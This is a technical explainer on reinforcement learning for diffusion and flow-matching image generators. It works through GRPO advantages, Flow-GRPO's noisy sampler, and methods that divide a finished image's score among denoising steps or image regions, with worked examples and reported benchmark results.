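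$$g = z_1\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_T)$$

Its average is 1 for any number of steps $T$, because only the product of $z_1$ with itself has a nonzero average. Its variance is $T + 1$. Going from one step to 40 adds 39 irrelevant steps and raises the variance from 2 to 41, so a program would need about 20 times as many images to estimate the average equally well, and about 20 times as many human judgements if people score the images.

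Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, reduces the noise. The baseline introduces no bias as long as it doesn't depend on the step's own draw, for the same reason that irrelevant steps cancel out. DDPO subtracts a running average of the rewards for each prompt, then divides by their standard deviation. This removes noise caused by some prompts being easier than others, but every step in a trajectory still gets the same adjusted reward.

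DPOK can use a more precise baseline, for which Fan and colleagues trained a second network to predict the final reward from the noisy latent $x_t$. In the example above, an accurate prediction made after the earliest step would equal the reward, so the later steps would be multiplied by zero and the variance would fall from 41 back to 2. If the decisive draw came at the last step instead, no baseline could predict it, and all the earlier steps would still add noise. This suggests that in image generators such a baseline should work better for faults in layout, which the early steps settle, than for a blemish that appears at the end. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", the learned baseline raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51, which is a large gain, but ImageReward was also the reward model used in training.

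The starting noise is another source of luck. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes that when a sampler adds noise at each step, images vary because of both that noise and the starting point. If a favourable starting point leads to a good picture, the program credits all the steps that followed. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed more than 200 recent papers, name high variance as one of the main drawbacks of spreading one reward evenly across the steps. Many of those papers, including *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, give the steps unequal weights instead.

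### GRPO with four images

GRPO avoids both the running average and the second network by using the other images in a group as the baseline. As a formula, the advantage of image $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a person rates four images 1, 0, 0 and 1, and each image took three denoising steps. The average rating is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the good images get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 and the bad ones get −1. Every step inherits its image's advantage:

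| Image | Rating | Early step | Middle step | Late step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Suppose image B had an excellent composition and failed only because the late step spoiled a face. Training still makes B's early step less likely. If the early steps of A and D produced similar compositions, their positive advantages partly offset this, but that depends on having enough images.

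The program puts these advantages into the clipped expression, averages over all steps and images, and usually subtracts a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}_{i,t} \Big]$$

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the basic policy gradient for language models and concludes that it assigns credit between outputs but not within them. The same algebra applies to denoising steps, and *AdaGRPO* (2026) still starts from the GRPO objective for images.

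If a person gives all four images a 1, or all four a 0, every reward minus the average is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs normally add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is then zero. The group affects the weights only through the KL penalty, even though someone has judged four images.

When images are marked only good or bad, all the images in a group often get the same mark, and the group then provides no training signal. If the generator succeeds on a prompt 10 percent of the time, the probability of identical marks in a group of four is $0.9^4 + 0.1^4$, or about 66 percent. In a group of 24 it is about 8 percent. Larger groups therefore waste fewer judgements on hard prompts. They also reward rare successes strongly, giving a single good image among 24 an advantage of 4.8.

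A larger group doesn't help if the generator never succeeds. Black and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained on prompts that showed 45 animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". They argue that training on this prompt alone would probably not have improved it, because there would have been no reward to learn from. It improved because what the model learned from the other prompts transferred to dolphins.

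The team did not train on the dolphin prompt separately to confirm this. The reward based on LLaVA was also graded, so failed images could still get different scores. The argument would be stronger if a person marked each image good or bad, since every failure would then get the same mark. Other results in the paper support transfer, since the trained models also improved on animals and everyday objects they had not trained on, and on a new activity, taking an exam.

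### Flow-GRPO: adding randomness to the sampler

Policy gradients learn from random draws, but flow-matching models normally generate images with no randomness after the starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify two difficulties with this in *Flow-GRPO*. The ratio $\rho_t$ requires the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation to obtain for a deterministic sampler. The model also has little chance to find better images if it always follows the same path from a given starting point.

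Their solution is to add noise at each step and adjust the step to compensate. The ordinary sampler takes a step of size $h$ by subtracting $h\,v_\theta$ from the latent. Flow-GRPO uses

$$x_{s-h} = x_s - h\,v_\theta - h\,\frac{\sigma_s^2}{2s}\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_s \sqrt{h}\; z, \qquad \hat\epsilon = x_s + (1-s)\,v_\theta$$

where $z$ is fresh noise and $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise already in the latent. The step removes a little more of the old noise to make room for the new. Take the earlier example of a number whose clean value is 2 and whose noise value is −1, at $s = 0.8$. The latent is −0.4, the velocity is −3, and an ordinary step of 0.1 leads to −0.1. At the noise level the team used, $\sigma_s$ is 1.4. The correction moves the average to about 0.02, and the sampler draws from a bell curve around it with a spread of 0.44.

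Individual trajectories now differ from those of the deterministic sampler, but in theory the latents at each noise level keep the same distribution, and so do the finished images. Before training, 40-step images from the two samplers looked equally good. Each step again draws the next latent from a bell curve, so the program can calculate the ratios and the KL penalty exactly.

The setting $a$ controls the amount of noise through $\sigma_s = a\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$. At $a = 0.1$, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Increasing $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, but increasing it further to 1.0 brought no additional benefit. Still more noise ruined the images, so the reward stayed at zero.

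The team also cut the number of steps used to generate each training image from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Images made in 10 steps have colour shifts and blurred detail, but GRPO only compares images within a group, and comparing rough images still provides a useful signal. The team tested the trained model with the usual 40 steps.

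Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, with groups of 24 images. An object detector, a text-reading program and PickScore supplied the rewards, and no people judged the results. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, above the 0.84 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 50 to 95 percent on counting, from 24 to 99 percent on the positions of objects, and from 59 to 92 percent on writing requested text. In a separate run, the average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31. Training on pictures of two to four objects also improved accuracy on requests for five or six, from 13 to 48 percent.

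These experiments are also relevant to the disagreement over whether a KL penalty achieves more than early stopping. Runs with and without the penalty both reached 0.95 on GenEval, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. The penalty slowed training but gave a better model at the same GenEval score. When the team trained on PickScore without a penalty, image quality remained steady, but the images converged on one style and different starting noise produced almost the same picture.

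Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with several other methods, keeping the group size the same and changing only how the model was updated. One trained on the best image in each group, another weighted all the images by reward, and a third applied DPO to the best and worst. Some versions regularly collected new images from the updated model, while others kept using the original model. Flow-GRPO outperformed them all, and reward weighting did not improve over time. This agrees with what Black and colleagues found on an older kind of generator, although some later methods return to weighting finished images in other ways.

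### Training with noise and generating without it

Developers usually return to the deterministic sampler after training because it is faster and more consistent. The two samplers are equivalent for the original model only because its output correctly describes how the latents are distributed at each noise level, and training on finished images does not preserve this property. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, point out that the reward constrains only where a trajectory ends. The model can learn steps that lead to good images when the sampler adds noise but to different images when it doesn't.

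They prove that when the noise is strong, the resulting gap in reward grows no faster than the square of the noise level. The proof assumes that the model's output and the reward change smoothly, and the bound depends on how smooth they are, which is hard to establish for a large network.

The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on PickScore and regularly scored images from both samplers. The noisy sampler scored slightly higher, by the amounts shown in the table.

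| Training steps | Gap in PickScore | Gap in ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.115 | 0.160 |
| 600 | 0.118 | 0.028 |
| 1,400 | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| 1,476 | 0.907 | 0.564 |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two samplers shrinks as training improves the images. The ImageReward gap clearly shrank, but the gap in PickScore, the reward used in training, fluctuated between 0.09 and 0.18. There was also a gap before training, when the two samplers should be equivalent, probably because the equivalence is exact only for infinitely many tiny steps. The PickScore gap changed little until step 1,400, so nearly all of the improvement up to then carried over to the deterministic sampler. By step 1,476 training had collapsed, and the two samplers gave very different results.

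More noise during training can even help the deterministic sampler. In 200 steps of training on ImageReward, the sampler's score rose from 0.32 to 0.84 with the standard amount of noise, to 0.92 with 1.2 times as much, and to only 0.77 with 1.5 times as much. These are single runs scored by reward models, so the best setting may differ for other generators. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) instead applies GRPO to flow-matching models without converting them to a noisy sampler.

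## Dividing one score among steps and image regions

DDPO and GRPO give every denoising step the score of the finished image, whether or not the step helped. Several newer methods divide that score unevenly among the steps, or among parts of the image, without collecting more human feedback. Most use quantities the program already has, such as how far each step moved the latent.

### What a fair division would look like

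Let $V_t$ be the expected reward at latent $x_t$, meaning the average score if the current model finished many images from there. The step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ deserves credit for the change it makes in this expectation:

$$A_t = V_{t-1} - V_t$$

Adding up the changes over a trajectory cancels every intermediate value, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = V_0 - V_T = r(x_0, c) - V_T$$

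No randomness remains once the image is finished, so $V_0$ is the image's score. The credits for all the steps add up to that score minus the score expected at the start.

Suppose an image takes three steps. The expected reward is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first step, 0.7 after the second and 1.0 after the third. Crediting each step with the change it made gives +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3, which add up to 0.5. With a shared reward and a baseline of 0.5, each step gets +0.5 instead, so training makes the second step more likely even though it lowered the expected reward.

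A fair division would also remove most of the noise. In the earlier example of a 40-step generator where a single draw decides the reward, the other 39 steps would get zero, and the variance of the gradient estimate would fall from 41 to 2. Unlike DPOK's learned baseline, the ideal advantages achieve this reduction whichever step contains the deciding draw.

Measuring $V_t$ requires finishing several images from the same latent and scoring each one. Methods that need less computation multiply the image's advantage $A$ by a weight $w_t$ for each step. If the weights depend only on the step number, they act like separate learning rates, scaling each step's average contribution to the update without changing its direction. A small weight reduces noise if the step hardly affects the score, but slows learning if the step is important.

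### Discounts that favour late steps

Reinforcement learning often uses a discount, which gives earlier actions less credit for a reward. *Rhetorical Text-to-Image Generation via Two-layer Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies one to denoising in Rhet2Pix, a system for illustrating metaphors. Step $t$ gets $\gamma^t A$, where $A$ is the advantage, $\gamma$ is below 1, and $t$ counts down to 1 at the last step. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 40 steps, the last step would get 95 percent of the advantage and the first 13 percent.

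Rhet2Pix also uses GPT-4o to turn each metaphor into a series of increasingly detailed prompts, and it takes its rewards from automatic measures. The paper reports that Rhet2Pix produced better illustrations than GPT-4o and Grok-3, but these comparisons test the whole system, so they don't show whether the discount helped.

*Towards Better Alignment* (2025) also favours late steps, but does so by training the last steps first and gradually adding earlier, noisier ones.

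If an early random draw fixes the layout and the layout decides the score, that draw predicts the score better than any later one. Distance from the score therefore does not by itself weaken a step's connection to it. This limits the usual argument for favoring late steps, which is that the connection is clearer because few random draws come between those steps and the score.

### CoCA: credit for progress towards the final latent

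In *CoCA*, Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025) first tried fixed schedules that favour early steps. They made each step's weight proportional to the number of steps remaining, raised to a power $p$. Over 50 steps, the first step counts about 7 times as much as the last with $p = 0.5$, and about 350 times as much with $p = 1.5$. Compared with equal weights, $p = 0.5$ gave slightly higher CLIP and HPS v2 scores, and $p = 1.5$ gave lower scores.

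Their own method, CoCA, sets the weights separately for each trajectory. When the image is finished, CoCA computes the cosine similarity between each latent and the final one, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A step's share of the reward is its share of the total increase in similarity. If the similarity goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the three steps get 50, 40 and 10 percent. CoCA averages the similarity over windows of five steps to smooth out fluctuations.

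Much of this pattern comes from how the sampler removes noise and has little to do with the picture. For a flow-matching model, if the clean latent and the noise have equal length and are orthogonal, the similarity at noise level $s$ is $(1-s)/\sqrt{(1-s)^2+s^2}$. Four equal steps then get 32, 39, 24 and 5 percent of the credit, whatever the image shows. Liao and colleagues found that the pattern varied considerably between prompts, and only this variation distinguishes CoCA from a fixed schedule.

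The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on four reward models, using DDPO as the starting point. The table shows scores on prompts outside the training set. TDPO, a competing method, trains an extra network to estimate a baseline for each step.

| | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.63 | 21.67 | 0.53 | 27.69 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 21.81 | 1.01 | 28.44 |
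| TDPO | 7.27 | 21.96 | 0.94 | 28.61 |
| CoCA | 7.41 | 22.27 | 1.32 | 29.15 |

Liao and colleagues report that CoCA learned 25 to 100 percent faster for the same number of reward queries. The benefit was less consistent with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image and video generators. The HPS v2 score rose only from 37.13 to 37.20 when training used HPS v2 alone, but from 32.47 to 33.84 when it used HPS v2 and CLIP together. *Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (2026) also divides GRPO's advantage among steps according to how much each step increases similarity to the final latent.

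CoCA subtracts the prompt's average reward before dividing the score among the steps, then normalizes again afterwards. The first normalization turned out to be essential. With only the second, the training score fell from the untrained model's 5.57 to 4.11, while the full method raised it to 7.58. This is probably because raw aesthetic scores are all positive, so subtracting an average over all the steps gives steps with small shares a negative advantage even in the best images.

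Dividing the reward in CoCA changes the average gradient, although the paper argues that it doesn't because the shares add up to the original score. The paper's gradient formula multiplies each step's update by the sum of that step's share and the later ones, leaving out earlier shares. Ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore earlier rewards because later actions cannot affect them, but every share in CoCA is a fraction of the final score, which depends on all the steps. With four equal shares, the formula would multiply the steps' updates by 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so it favours early steps, which may be a good choice.

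### Weighting steps by the variance of their advantage

In *Selective Timestep Weighting and Advantage-Based Replay for Sample-Efficient Diffusion RLHF*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Mukhopadhyay (2026) start from the telescoping sum. They approximate the initial expectation by the average reward, so the ideal advantages of a trajectory must add up to $S = r - \bar r$. They then have to estimate each advantage knowing only this total.

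Suppose the advantages are independent draws from bell curves centred on zero, with variance $\sigma_t^2$ at step $t$. The variance of their sum is then $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$. The covariance of one advantage with the sum is just its own variance, because it is unrelated to the others. For bell curves, the best guess is the covariance divided by the variance of the sum, times the observed total:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_t \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}\, S$$

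Steps whose advantages vary more therefore get a larger share. In the earlier example, suppose the three steps' advantages typically vary by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The variances are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04, so the steps get 64, 7 and 29 percent of the total of 0.5, which is 0.32, 0.04 and 0.14. The true values were 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3.

Under the same model, the variance remaining in each step's contribution is $\sigma_t^2\,(1 - \sigma_t^2/\sum_i \sigma_i^2)$. The middle step's estimate of 0.04 therefore has a spread of about 0.10, so even the sign of that step's contribution is unknown.

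Zhu and colleagues estimated the real variances by denoising partway, finishing the image several times from there and measuring how much the final rewards varied. The variance fell steadily from the early steps to the late ones. Repeating this throughout training would require too many scores, so they substituted the average squared change in the latent, which requires no extra scores. If a step changes the latent by $h$, the reward changes by approximately the inner product of $h$ and the reward's gradient. When the direction of $h$ is random, the variance of that product grows with the squared length of $h$.

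Squaring the latent changes concentrates credit on the steps with the largest changes. If three steps change the latent by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, weights proportional to the changes would be 57, 29 and 14 percent, while weights proportional to their squares would be 76, 19 and 5 percent. The team also tried bell-shaped schedules centred on the early, middle or late steps. Of these, the early schedule did best and the late one worst, but squared latent change did best overall on all five rewards tested.

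The substitute has a weakness in principle, because most of a step's movement may be predictable, and predictable movement doesn't change the expected reward, however large. Liao and colleagues object that the size of a change doesn't show whether it was towards the final image.

### Replaying the most extreme trajectories

Zhu and colleagues also reuse old images. DDPO discards each batch after a few updates, but their program keeps the trajectories and scores from the last few rounds of training. After training on a new batch, it selects the stored trajectories with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and trains on them again. For example, if four stored trajectories had advantages of −2.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.8, it would choose the first and last. It deletes older trajectories because the current model would be unlikely to produce them.

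The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts naming animals. The table shows the rewards for animals outside the training set after 4,000 reward queries.

| | Aesthetic | Small file size | Large file size | ImageReward | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.44 | −118.8 | 118.8 | 0.48 | 0.284 |
| DDPO | 5.48 | −112.8 | 124.5 | 0.53 | 0.289 |
| DDPO with weighting and replay | 5.66 | −44.3 | 233.3 | 0.71 | 0.300 |

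The paper claims that existing methods need two to six times as many reward queries to reach the same score. Weighting and replay each helped on their own, and replaying extreme trajectories worked better than replaying random ones. CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, were slightly higher than DDPO's on three of the five rewards and slightly lower on the other two.

Reward models and a file-size calculation supplied all the scores here, but human judges could handle 4,000 queries. At five cents and five seconds each, the queries would cost $200 and take about five and a half hours. DDPO had barely begun to improve at that budget, so these gains are from early in training. Replay also adds updates for each query, which accounts for some of the improvement and requires more computation.

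Replay could repeatedly train the image model on human rating mistakes. If a person accidentally gives an excellent image the lowest rating, that image gets a large negative advantage, so the program is likely to choose it again. The experiments could not reveal this problem because they used reward models, which don't make accidental clicks.

### Training on only some of the steps

A weight of zero excludes a step from training and saves the computation for its update. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, propose AdaScope, which trains only on a middle range of steps. They argue that the image is too chaotic in the early steps for the final reward to be very informative about those steps. In the late steps the structure is settled, and further training mostly exaggerates small details that raise the reward model's score.

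AdaScope chooses the range of steps to train on separately for each prompt. At each step, it computes the predicted clean image and uses CLIP to measure how well that image matches the prompt. Training starts where the step-to-step change in this match becomes stable, and stops where the reward model's score for the predicted image levels off. The method uses automatic scores of unfinished images to choose the range, but the training signal is still the final score. On average, the range ran from step 5 to step 32, counted from the noise, which leaves out about 5 early steps and 18 late ones in a typical 50-step trajectory.

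With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DDPO, this reduced the time per batch from 4.55 to 2.65 minutes. The model reached a PickScore of 22 in 5.4 hours instead of 13.2. At that score, its images were more varied, with a diversity measure of 0.679 compared with 0.624. Adding AdaScope to three other methods also saved time, but the images did not always improve. When the preference-based method D3PO reached an aesthetic score of 7, its ImageReward score was 0.76 with AdaScope and 0.89 without it.

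Training with a fixed range from step 5 to step 32 needs no extra scores and took 2.45 minutes per batch, slightly less than with AdaScope's adaptive range. But the model learned less well, which suggests that the best range depends on the prompt. Reward models supplied the training scores. Yan and colleagues also had people and ChatGPT rate the finished images on five qualities, including structure and detail, and they report better results for their method than for competing methods.

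*Explore or Converge* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the steps but trains them toward different goals. It uses the final score only for the middle steps, with an added incentive for variety. It rewards the early steps for moving away from the starting noise and trains the late steps to converge stably. The early reward doesn't measure what people like, since a bad picture can be as far from the noise as a good one.

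### Why the rules disagree

The table compares the main rules and the conditions under which researchers tested them.

| Rule | Steps it favours | Generators | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount in Rhet2Pix | Late | Stable Diffusion | Match with the metaphor, aesthetics |
| CoCA | Early | Mainly Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic, PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2 |
| Squared latent change | Early | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | File size, aesthetic, ImageReward, HPS v2 |
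| AdaScope | Middle | Several versions of Stable Diffusion | Aesthetic, PickScore, file size, text |

The evidence for favoring early steps is stronger than the evidence for favoring late ones. Zhu and colleagues compared schedules directly and measured the variance of the final reward, while the results for Rhet2Pix don't separate the effect of the discount from that of the rest of the system. AdaScope's results conflict with the rules favoring early steps less than its argument suggests, because it leaves out many more late steps than early ones.

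AdaScope and the variance rule also rest on opposite conclusions from the same observation, that the outcome is most uncertain near pure noise. Yan and colleagues conclude that early steps are too unpredictable to train, while Zhu and colleagues conclude that early steps have the most influence. Under the ideal division, a step matters more if its draw changes the expected reward more, which supports Zhu and colleagues. But if later draws undo most of what an early draw did, that early step has little influence, however chaotic the latent looks. AdaScope's theory is about how strongly neighbouring latents are correlated and is not directly about rewards.

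Part of the disagreement may come from the rewards, according to *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026), which measured where different rewards become informative. The team added various amounts of noise to images from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium then finished each noisy image 16 times, and the team averaged the scores. The finished images keep the qualities of the stronger generator's image when there is little noise, but lose them as the noise increases. If the average score is 0.9 from one noise level and 0.6 from the next higher level, the step between them has a gain of ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. The intermediate scores cancel when the gains are added, so the sum measures the total information in the reward.

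GenEval, ImageReward and a test of legible text had their largest gains in the early steps. The gains for PickScore, HPS v2, the aesthetic score and the CLIP score were spread almost evenly across the steps. A rule tuned on object counts may therefore work poorly for a reward that measures beauty. A person's overall verdict combines both kinds of quality, so no single schedule is likely to fit it perfectly.

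Rewards cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Zhu and colleagues found that early weighting also worked best for the aesthetic score and HPS v2, where Chen and colleagues measured nearly flat gains. The two teams used different generators and samplers, which could matter because policy gradients learn from the random part of each step. In Flow-GRPO, the noise setting is nine times as large at $s = 0.9$ as at $s = 0.1$, so early draws can affect the image more just because they are larger. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) weights the steps by noise level. Zhu and colleagues tried a similar rule on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it did worse than weighting by squared latent change.

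ReCAST uses the measured gains to give each reward its own schedule. The user sets each reward's total weight, and ReCAST shifts it towards the steps where that reward is most informative. The combined weight of all the rewards stays the same at every step.

With four training rewards, including one for legible text, the combined score was 2.920 for ReCAST and 2.867 for constant weights, and ReCAST won 11 of 15 matched runs. When GenEval replaced the text reward, the two methods tied on the training rewards. The score on HPSv3, which neither method trained on, fell from 9.19 to 8.02 with constant weights and to 8.58 with ReCAST. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred ReCAST's images in 57 percent of comparisons on text prompts. The gains are modest, and no people judged the images. But the method needs the extra scores only once, before training, and a reward model could provide them even if people later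 supply the training scores.

### Credit for regions of the image

A score also covers the whole picture, although a portrait can have a good face and a bad hand. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit by location. Many recent generators split the latent into small square patches, and the method calculates a separate probability ratio for each patch at each step, whereas Flow-GRPO calculates one for the whole latent. Separate ratios are possible because the sampler adds independent noise at every position.

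With a separate ratio for each patch, clipping limits only the patches that have changed too far. With a single ratio for the whole latent, small changes multiply. If a latent has 1,000 patches and each becomes 0.1 percent more likely, the ratio is $1.001^{1000}$, or about 2.7. Clipping would then block any further increase, although no patch has changed much.

The method then gives each patch a different share of the advantage. It calculates how sensitive a reward model's score is to small changes at each position in the finished image. The team expected high sensitivity to mark the important parts, but found that it often marked irrelevant background. The program therefore reverses the map and gives more credit where the sensitivity $G$ is low:

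$$S = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{G - \text{median}(G)}{\tau\,\text{MAD}(G)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model, and MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. The team preferred this smooth map to one that cuts out objects with hard edges. But at the best setting, $\tau = 0.1$, a position one MAD above the median gets almost no credit, and a position one MAD below gets almost full credit. By definition, half of all positions are at least that far from the median, so at least half of the map is nearly binary before the program reduces it to patches.

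With this method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.95 on GenEval after 1,800 training steps, compared with 0.92 after 4,800 steps with Flow-GRPO. Most of the speedup came from the separate ratios, and the credit map only raised the final score further. The automatic GenEval test provided both the training reward and the final score. It cannot produce a sensitivity map, so the maps came from PickScore and ImageReward, whose scores may depend on different parts of the picture.

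The map also can't mark one part of an image as good and another as bad, because it multiplies the image's advantage by a positive number for every patch. If the whole portrait scores below average, training discourages the good face along with the bad hand, although perhaps less strongly.

### People marking where an image is wrong

A person can supply this missing information by marking the good and bad areas. Kordzanganeh, Keshvary and Arian (2024), in *Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models*, extend DDPO to feedback of this kind. The user colours parts of the image as good or bad, and the program shrinks the marks to the size of the latent. Each position $i$ then learns from its own reward $r_i$:

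$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i r_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(x_{t-1}^{(i)} \mid x_t, c\big)\right]$$

DDPO would train every position in the image on the sum of all the rewards. If a portrait's face gets +1 and its hand gets −1, the sum is zero and the model learns nothing from the portrait. With separate rewards, training makes that face more likely and that hand less likely.

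This division ignores how one region influences another. A draw in the corner of an early latent can change the composition of the whole picture, but the formula credits it only with what ends up in that corner. The approximation should work better for late steps, whose changes are more local. The marks show where a fault is but not which step caused it, so every step at that position gets the same reward.

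To test the method with human feedback, one author marked the trees in a single landscape +2 and the lake −2, then marked a new version after each update. After 15 rounds, the trees had increased and the lake had shrunk. Reversing the marks produced the opposite result. This is one of the few experiments of its kind in which a person supplied the training signal, but it involved one image and one judge, who knew what the method was supposed to do. It also did not compare marking regions with the faster approach of rating the whole image.

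When software provides the marks, the generator can exploit the software's errors. In another experiment, a program that recognizes hair gave negative rewards to hair in portraits of men on a beach. It misidentified part of one man's hat as hair, and the generator learned to draw the hat so that the program no longer made that error.

### Lucky steps and good ones

Two trajectories can both start with an expected reward of 0.5 and end with a score of 1.0, even if an early step raises the expected reward to 0.8 in the first and lowers it to 0.4 in the second, where a later step makes up the loss. If the latents moved by the same amounts and made the same progress towards their final images, CoCA and the variance rule give both early steps the same positive credit, although the second one made a good image less likely.

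Over many images, the lucky step also appears in trajectories where no other step rescues the image, and the negative scores then correct the mistake. Sensible weights can reduce the number of images this takes, but they cannot identify the lucky step in a single trajectory. Movement, similarity and noise level are only proxies for a step's contribution, and Liao and colleagues state that theirs is "not a causal or counterfactual attribution". Region maps based on a reward model's sensitivity have the same limit, because they don't show how the score would have changed if the generator had drawn that region differently. Finding that out requires generating the alternative image and scoring it.

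## Measuring a step's contribution with extra scores

Dividing credit ideally among the steps requires knowing the expected reward before and after each one, which a single score for the finished image doesn't provide. A program can instead score a preview of the picture at each step, finish the picture several times from the same latent, or train a network to predict the final score from the noisy latent. Researchers have tested all three methods with automatic rewards. Some need about ten times as many scores as ordinary GRPO, which would be a serious obstacle if people gave the scores.

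### Rewarding the gain at each step

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, makes a preview of the finished picture from the latent at every step and scores it with an ordinary reward model. If $r_t$ is the score of the preview made from $x_t$, the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ receives the gain

$$g_t = r_{t-1} - r_t$$

The gains add up to the final score minus the first preview's score, so their total can be large only if the final image scores well. Rewarding the preview scores directly would train the generator to make attractive previews rather than good final images.

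All the images in a group start from the same noise, so they share the first preview and differ only because of the random draws during generation. The program then pools the gains from all steps of all images, subtracts their average from each, and divides by their standard deviation. The table shows this for two images with three steps each.

| | Early step | Middle step | Late step |
|---|---|---|---|
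| Gains of image A | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gains of image B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Advantages of image A | 1.85 | −1.39 | −0.46 |
| Advantages of image B | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 |

Both images improve by 0.30 in total, so their final scores are equal and GRPO would get no training signal from them. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO makes A's early step more likely and its middle step less likely. Both late steps raised the score but get a negative advantage, because their gains are below the pooled average. An offset like this, which is the same for every image, cancels out over many images but adds noise.

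The team measured gains on 256 prompts and found the largest in the early steps. Pooling preserves this difference, whereas normalizing each step separately gives every step the same influence. In the team's test, normalizing separately slowed training but didn't change the final reward much.

### Why early previews are unreliable

A preview made in a single pass is an average of the pictures that could still emerge, and its score can differ from the average of their scores. Suppose a hand is equally likely to end up raised, in a picture that scores 0.9, or lowered, in one that scores 0.7. The expected reward is 0.8, but a preview with two faint hands might score 0.3. When the next step settles the hand in either position, the score jumps, so the step is credited with a large gain even if the hand ends up lowered, which is the worse result.

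Reward models are also trained on sharp, finished images, so blurry ones fall outside their training data. *Towards Better Alignment* rejects scoring the predicted clean image for this reason. In its example of a 20-step trajectory, the predicted image is unclear at most steps.

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reduces the blur by running five quick deterministic passes from each latent to make the preview. The preview is sharper, but it shows only one of the possible pictures. In the example, it would score either 0.9 or 0.7, which is still 0.1 away from the expected reward. The paper is inconsistent about how much the extra passes help. According to its main text, one to three passes give a noisy training signal, but in its appendix, training with two, five or eight passes worked about equally well.

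The random sampler causes a further problem, because it leaves some noise in the finished images. In the earlier example of a Flow-GRPO step from $s = 0.8$ to $s = 0.7$, the noise in the new latent should have a spread of 0.7. The sampler keeps 0.58 of the old noise and adds fresh noise with a spread of 0.44, which together give $\sqrt{0.58^2 + 0.44^2}$, or about 0.73. The excess builds up over the steps. The team therefore also tried a different update:

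$$x_{s-h} = (1-s+h)\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{(s-h)^2 - \sigma^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma z$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the predicted clean latent, $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $z$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma$ is the spread of the fresh noise. The predicted and fresh noise now have a combined spread of exactly $s-h$. Both Flow-GRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster with this sampler, and the stepwise version stayed ahead.

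### How well the plain gain works

The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO needed a third to a half as many updates as Flow-GRPO to reach a given reward, and 20 to 40 percent less time overall. It also ended with a higher reward in three of four settings.

The advantage was smaller on GenEval, a test that neither model had trained on. After training on PickScore, the stepwise model scored 0.71 and the Flow-GRPO model 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the original model. Those scores are for images made with classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. When the team trained and tested without guidance, both models scored 0.60.

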